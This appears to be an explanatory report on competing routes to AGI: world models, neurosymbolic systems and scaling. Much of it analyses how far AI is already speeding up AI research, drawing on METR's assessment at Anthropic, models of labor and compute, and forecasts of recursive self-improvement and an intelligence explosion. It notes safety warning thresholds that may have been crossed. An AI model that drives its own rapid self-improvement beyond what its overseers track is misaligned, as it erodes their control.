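*LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a personal project, ran into the same limit. Bai trained a small JEPA on the game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines did, and it could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. When the goal was farther away, it couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. One small model proves little about the method, but it shows that a system can predict a game well without being able to get through it.

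Researchers are making progress on longer plans. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained a JEPA to suggest actions as well as predict their effects, so that it no longer had to search without guidance. Its success rate was 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs, and 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6%.

LeCun left Meta to develop these ideas at AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. The company aims to build world models that have lasting memory and can plan within safety limits, for use in factories, robots, wearable devices and health care. Sacra's *AMI Labs* says the company intends to sell both an online service and a version customers can run themselves, but was still doing basic research in March 2026.

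This approach also depends on scale. Oliver Cameron, whose startup Odyssey builds world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will need far more data, and suitable video is harder to find than text. Some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

A different architecture may also be unnecessary, because language models can form world models. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never seen. Another model learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. Language models can also write world models as code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when Zeng and colleagues had it record the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as programs.

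### Adding symbols

Neurosymbolic researchers want to combine neural networks with explicit concepts and rules, the approach that dominated AI in the 1970s. Yuan Cao, co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, no matter how tightly its makers weave it. Cao wants a system to keep revising a graph of concepts after training, and thinks this would let it come up with ideas that weren't in its training data.

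The company's main demonstration is inconclusive. Its system, asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet, suggested a layered structure modeled on a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 suggested something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem, and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades.

Case and Danger offer a better test in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program AlexNot, which contains no neural network, solves ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public set at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning can show some fluid intelligence without a neural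 network. They also argue that more symbolic reasoning could help AI build reliable models of cause and effect that people can read and verify, though they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. The puzzle scores support only part of this. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, so there is little reason to think that scaled-up neural networks can't solve such puzzles.

### An "age of research"

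In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He argued that developers can no longer count on getting the next advance by scaling up a known recipe, though he did not reject scale itself.

Sutskever's dates are too neat, since o1 came out of research in the middle of his supposed age of scaling. The improvement in pretraining during 2026 also suggests he dismissed scaling pretraining too early, unless most of that improvement came from new methods. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress, in which better algorithms contributed more than extra compute, fits Sutskever's view better. But those algorithms improved language models, and none of the proposals to replace such models has yet produced a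 comparable gain.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less certain. He thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The estimate is hard to test because people could disagree about what counts as a big idea. If developers achieved continual learning by retraining models every hour, some would call that a breakthrough and others ordinary engineering. Hassabis's view explains why a company might scale up language models and look for alternatives at the same time. OpenAI seems to be doing both. It hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer design behind today's language models, to study new architectures.

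### Whether language models get there first

Even if one of these alternatives would eventually work better, language models have a large head start. Ineffable's $1.1 billion is about what Anthropic took in every six days in the third quarter of 2026. At Dylan Patel's estimate of $10–15 million per megawatt, Ineffable could use that money to rent roughly 70 to 110 megawatts of compute for a year, while Anthropic began 2026 with almost 2,000. A new method would have to be much more efficient to catch up with language models on that budget.

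Developers of language models can also borrow whatever works, so an idea that began as an alternative could easily become a component of their systems. The V-JEPA 2 team connected its encoder to a language model to answer questions about video, and RL itself came from the tradition that Silver and Sutton now want to revive.

The head start matters less for physical work, where language models have no comparable lead. It would also matter less if someone built a system that learned from as little experience as a person does. Such a system could be very valuable even if it came after the first AGI, because it could learn jobs that offer too few attempts for today's RL to work.

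Language models might also find the missing ideas themselves. Marblestone says scaling may not solve continual learning directly, but a scaled-up model doing research "might invent a way" to solve it. He doubts this will happen soon, because he expects these models to have trouble thinking beyond the methods that produced them.

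## Forecasts and AI-run research

Many forecasts of AGI now center on Marblestone's idea that a scaled-up model might invent whatever it lacks. People who agree about how RL scales and what it costs can still give dates for AGI more than ten years apart. They disagree mainly about how fast research will go once AI does much of it.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

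That wording gives no date and doesn't define a current approach. OpenAI had announced o1 only six months earlier, so a respondent could have regarded large-scale RL as a new approach, answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within ten years. The survey is good evidence that researchers doubted existing approaches, but it is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Other forecasts can already be checked. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. His own guess about FrontierMath had been far too low. The public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized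 revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

Forecasters can easily underestimate the combined revenue of AI companies because its growth rate rises as faster-growing companies gain share, an effect that has little to do with AI. Todd calculated in an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

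Todd's results are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow growth in test scores and sales. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because they cover only predictions that came due within 18 months. A forecaster who greatly underestimated FrontierMath scores could still be right that models will struggle with work nobody knows how to score.

### Getting round the limits of scale

If algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, as it has recently, better methods would take nearly eight years to replace the millionfold increase in RL compute that Ord estimated. Doubling the pace of research would shorten that to 3.9 years, and a tenfold increase would shorten it to about nine months. On this argument, the pace of research matters more than electricity and chips, and AI could raise that pace by doing the research itself. Researchers call this loop, in which AI helps build better AI, recursive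 self-improvement.

The argument has changed several people's forecasts, including Dwarkesh Patel's. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

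AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics, and accepts that AI has progressed more on problems with a clear answer. But Patel thinks this weakness matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, while AI companies will use a recipe that trains a better model even if nobody understands it.

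Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers had already identified its main ingredient, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might therefore have found the transformer sooner.

Hindsight makes the discovery in this example look easier than it was, because researchers now know which of the many ideas of 2015 were worth combining and what to test the result on. Patel's argument is more persuasive for improvements that a developer can measure in a small experiment than for changes of direction, such as the move from games to predicting text.

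### Objections to Patel's argument

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers several readers, including one who works with AI every day and said it was nowhere near as capable as Patel's essay implied. Patel largely agrees, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not do the job of Patel's video editor. But GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. If AI becomes very good at AI research in particular, Patel expects it to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be better in all areas.

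Cindy Wu argues that before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define one that can't be gamed, and then find data and practice tasks that teach the right thing. Wu regards this as most of the work of making AGI.

Patel replies that AI research already has such scores, including pretraining loss on held-out text. Others would be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods developed for one purpose tend to be useful for others. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

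Some of these measures have already proved less reliable than Patel suggests. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but was less capable overall. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than people did, but Patel says models of that generation still can't edit video. An AI researcher could improve all of these scores and still leave much of the gap between models and people.

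Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Patel concludes that machine-learning researchers can make these improvements without expertise in other fields, so AI systems that do research could make them too. This answers Wu's objection well for pretraining, but the objection also covers the practice tasks used in RL, and creating a task that teaches good legal judgment probably does require someone who knows law.

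### What METR found at Anthropic

Patel's essay cites evidence that AI has already sped up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

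Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it changes with the method of analysis:

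| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. A slow period before October 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive.

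Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. Several later unreleased models also scored above the old trend, which makes a single jump less likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale RL reached Anthropic a year late. By October 2026, METR tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. AI was still mostly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

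Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

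Anthropic had been more cautious in its own public statement in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

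### How much faster researchers work

Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual researchers are often far higher than a factor of two. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, so the number deserves little weight.

Another estimate starts from code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) used a standard economic model to estimate what the increase would mean for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time, an eightfold rise in code output would multiply total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the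 new code is as good and as concise as the old, and it leaves out any help with work other than coding.

People also report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant said AI tools made work three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in its value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

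Controlled experiments avoid relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model to a later one, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot used a single task with an obvious way to measure success.

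Companies also measure how much of their research AI does. Patel cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for the claim that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

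These shares don't convert easily into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly bring it close to full automation by the end of that year. But if people still had to do even a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast.

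### Ten times the labor, 3.5 times the progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple model of this, which Ryan Greenblatt devised:

research progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times faster researchers work than they would without AI, and C is how many times more compute they have for experiments. If both rise tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. If L rises tenfold and C stays fixed, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Hiring ten times as many people would help less than making the same people ten times faster, because the larger group would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

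Models also improve because companies use more compute to train them. Greenblatt estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from this source and two thirds from better algorithms. Faster research therefore raises the overall pace to

⅔ × (research speed-up) + ⅓

With a research speed-up of 3.5, overall AI progress is about 2.7 times as fast. Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. The table shows results for all three versions, with compute for experiments held fixed.

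| Exponent on labor | Research speed-up from 10 times the labor | Overall speed-up from 10 times the labor | Labor needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 21 times |

The form of the equation matters as well. In Greenblatt's version, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. An alternative treats the two more like a cook and an oven, where a faster cook soon has nothing to do but wait:

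research progress = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/C)

With compute fixed, ten times the labor now gives a speed-up of 2.0, and unlimited labor gives only 2.2. The two equations give similar results for small changes, so evidence from a period of modest AI help can't show which is more accurate. Greenblatt thinks the first is more accurate but trusts it only for increases of less than about 30 times, which recursive self-improvement would soon exceed.

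### Dividing the credit

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar model to work backward from the speed of overall progress to the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. If overall progress is twice as fast, progress in algorithms must be about 2 to 3 times as fast, because growth in training compute has not sped up. If labor and compute matter equally, researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of 12 times.

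If Cotra is right, AI has already had an enormous effect on research, and better models could speed it up much more. But the calculation assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably didn't. When AI lets researchers implement and test many more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute.

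Suppose AI doubled the speed of researchers and Anthropic doubled the researchers' compute in response. Greenblatt's equation gives a doubling of progress, with a factor of 1.46 from labor and 1.37 from compute. On a log scale, labor contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. If the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI is split in the same proportions, 44% stays with AI and 36% moves to compute, so AI no longer explains most of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this question, because compute for experiments is a separate expense and, by Dylan Patel's estimate, a much larger one.

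Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a company in Anthropic's position would want to do. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that it was eager for more compute, but also that additional compute had become costly. If it had, the company may have bought less than the model implies, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

The dispute is also partly about what "due to AI" means. If the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made ideas easy to test, neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could be right in that sense. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government considering a limit on compute for research, which Tadepalli thinks the analysis favors. In the example, a company that doubled its researchers' speed without adding compute would speed up by 46%, not 100%.

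The correction also weakens Cotra's inference. If compute for experiments grew in step with labor, researchers would need to be only two to three times as fast to produce the same acceleration. That speedup is much closer to METR's estimate from code output than to the staff poll.

### How well anyone knows the exponents

Nobody outside the AI companies has measured these exponents directly. Doing so would require periods in which labor grew and compute didn't, or the reverse. The companies have expanded both together, so many combinations of exponents fit the same record of progress.

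Anthropic's earlier statements imply a much lower exponent than Greenblatt's. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported that staff felt about four times as productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. In Greenblatt's model, that would put the exponent on labor at about 0.25. Greenblatt thought this was far too low. He also doubted that staff were really four times as productive, and guessed the figure was about 1.55. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate surprised even people who study the question closely.

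Whether AI-run research would keep accelerating depends on the same exponents. Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and each doubling of AI's efficiency doubles the labor available. Assume, for illustration, that each doubling also requires 1.3 times as much research as the one before. With an exponent of 0.55, each doubling speeds up research by a factor of 1.46, so the next doubling takes 89% as long and progress accelerates. With an exponent of 0.3, research speeds up by a factor of 1.23, so each doubling takes 6% longer than the last and progress slows. Greenblatt considers both exponents at least somewhat plausible.

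Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. That is some evidence against the lower exponents, but Anthropic redacted the details. OpenAI is more cautious about its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says agents have helped its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to rise by less than those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

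### Different dates for different events

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mostly about the acceleration question. Patel (2026) interviewed them together in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo sees an over 50% chance, and Erdil about a 20% chance, of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

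Erdil doubts there will be what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AI uses a fixed pool of chips and real-world data so much more efficiently that it produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He accepts that AI will speed up research but thinks there is too little evidence that each improvement would lead to another for many rounds. In the interview, he gave the scenario a 10–20% chance over three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

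Published dates are hard to compare because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
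| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Schulman | AI can do the work people do on computers | Three to four years |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Company goal of March 2028 |

Schulman gave his estimate in the September discussion with Millidge and O'Neill. He was predicting a narrower event than Erdil's full automation, so comparing "three to four years" directly with "2040" would exaggerate their disagreement. OpenAI's date is a target, and even with its automated researcher, people would still set priorities and judge results.

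Erdil's two forecasts are compatible. The 20% is his probability of a sudden acceleration, while his median of 2040 also allows for futures without one, in which progress continues to depend on more chips, more data and slower research. He still expects substantial progress in the near term, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

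People who doubt that RL will keep scaling well may still expect AGI soon. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that predicted slower progress as spending on RL grew, gave a median of three years to AGI, or about early 2029. Its forecast starts from the length of tasks that models can complete. That length was growing about tenfold a year, so even a few years of slower growth would increase it a lot.

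Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart. To move from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (even odds), Erdil would need evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. METR's report might have provided evidence that strong if Anthropic had published the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks. If progress kept accelerating while compute for experiments grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view.
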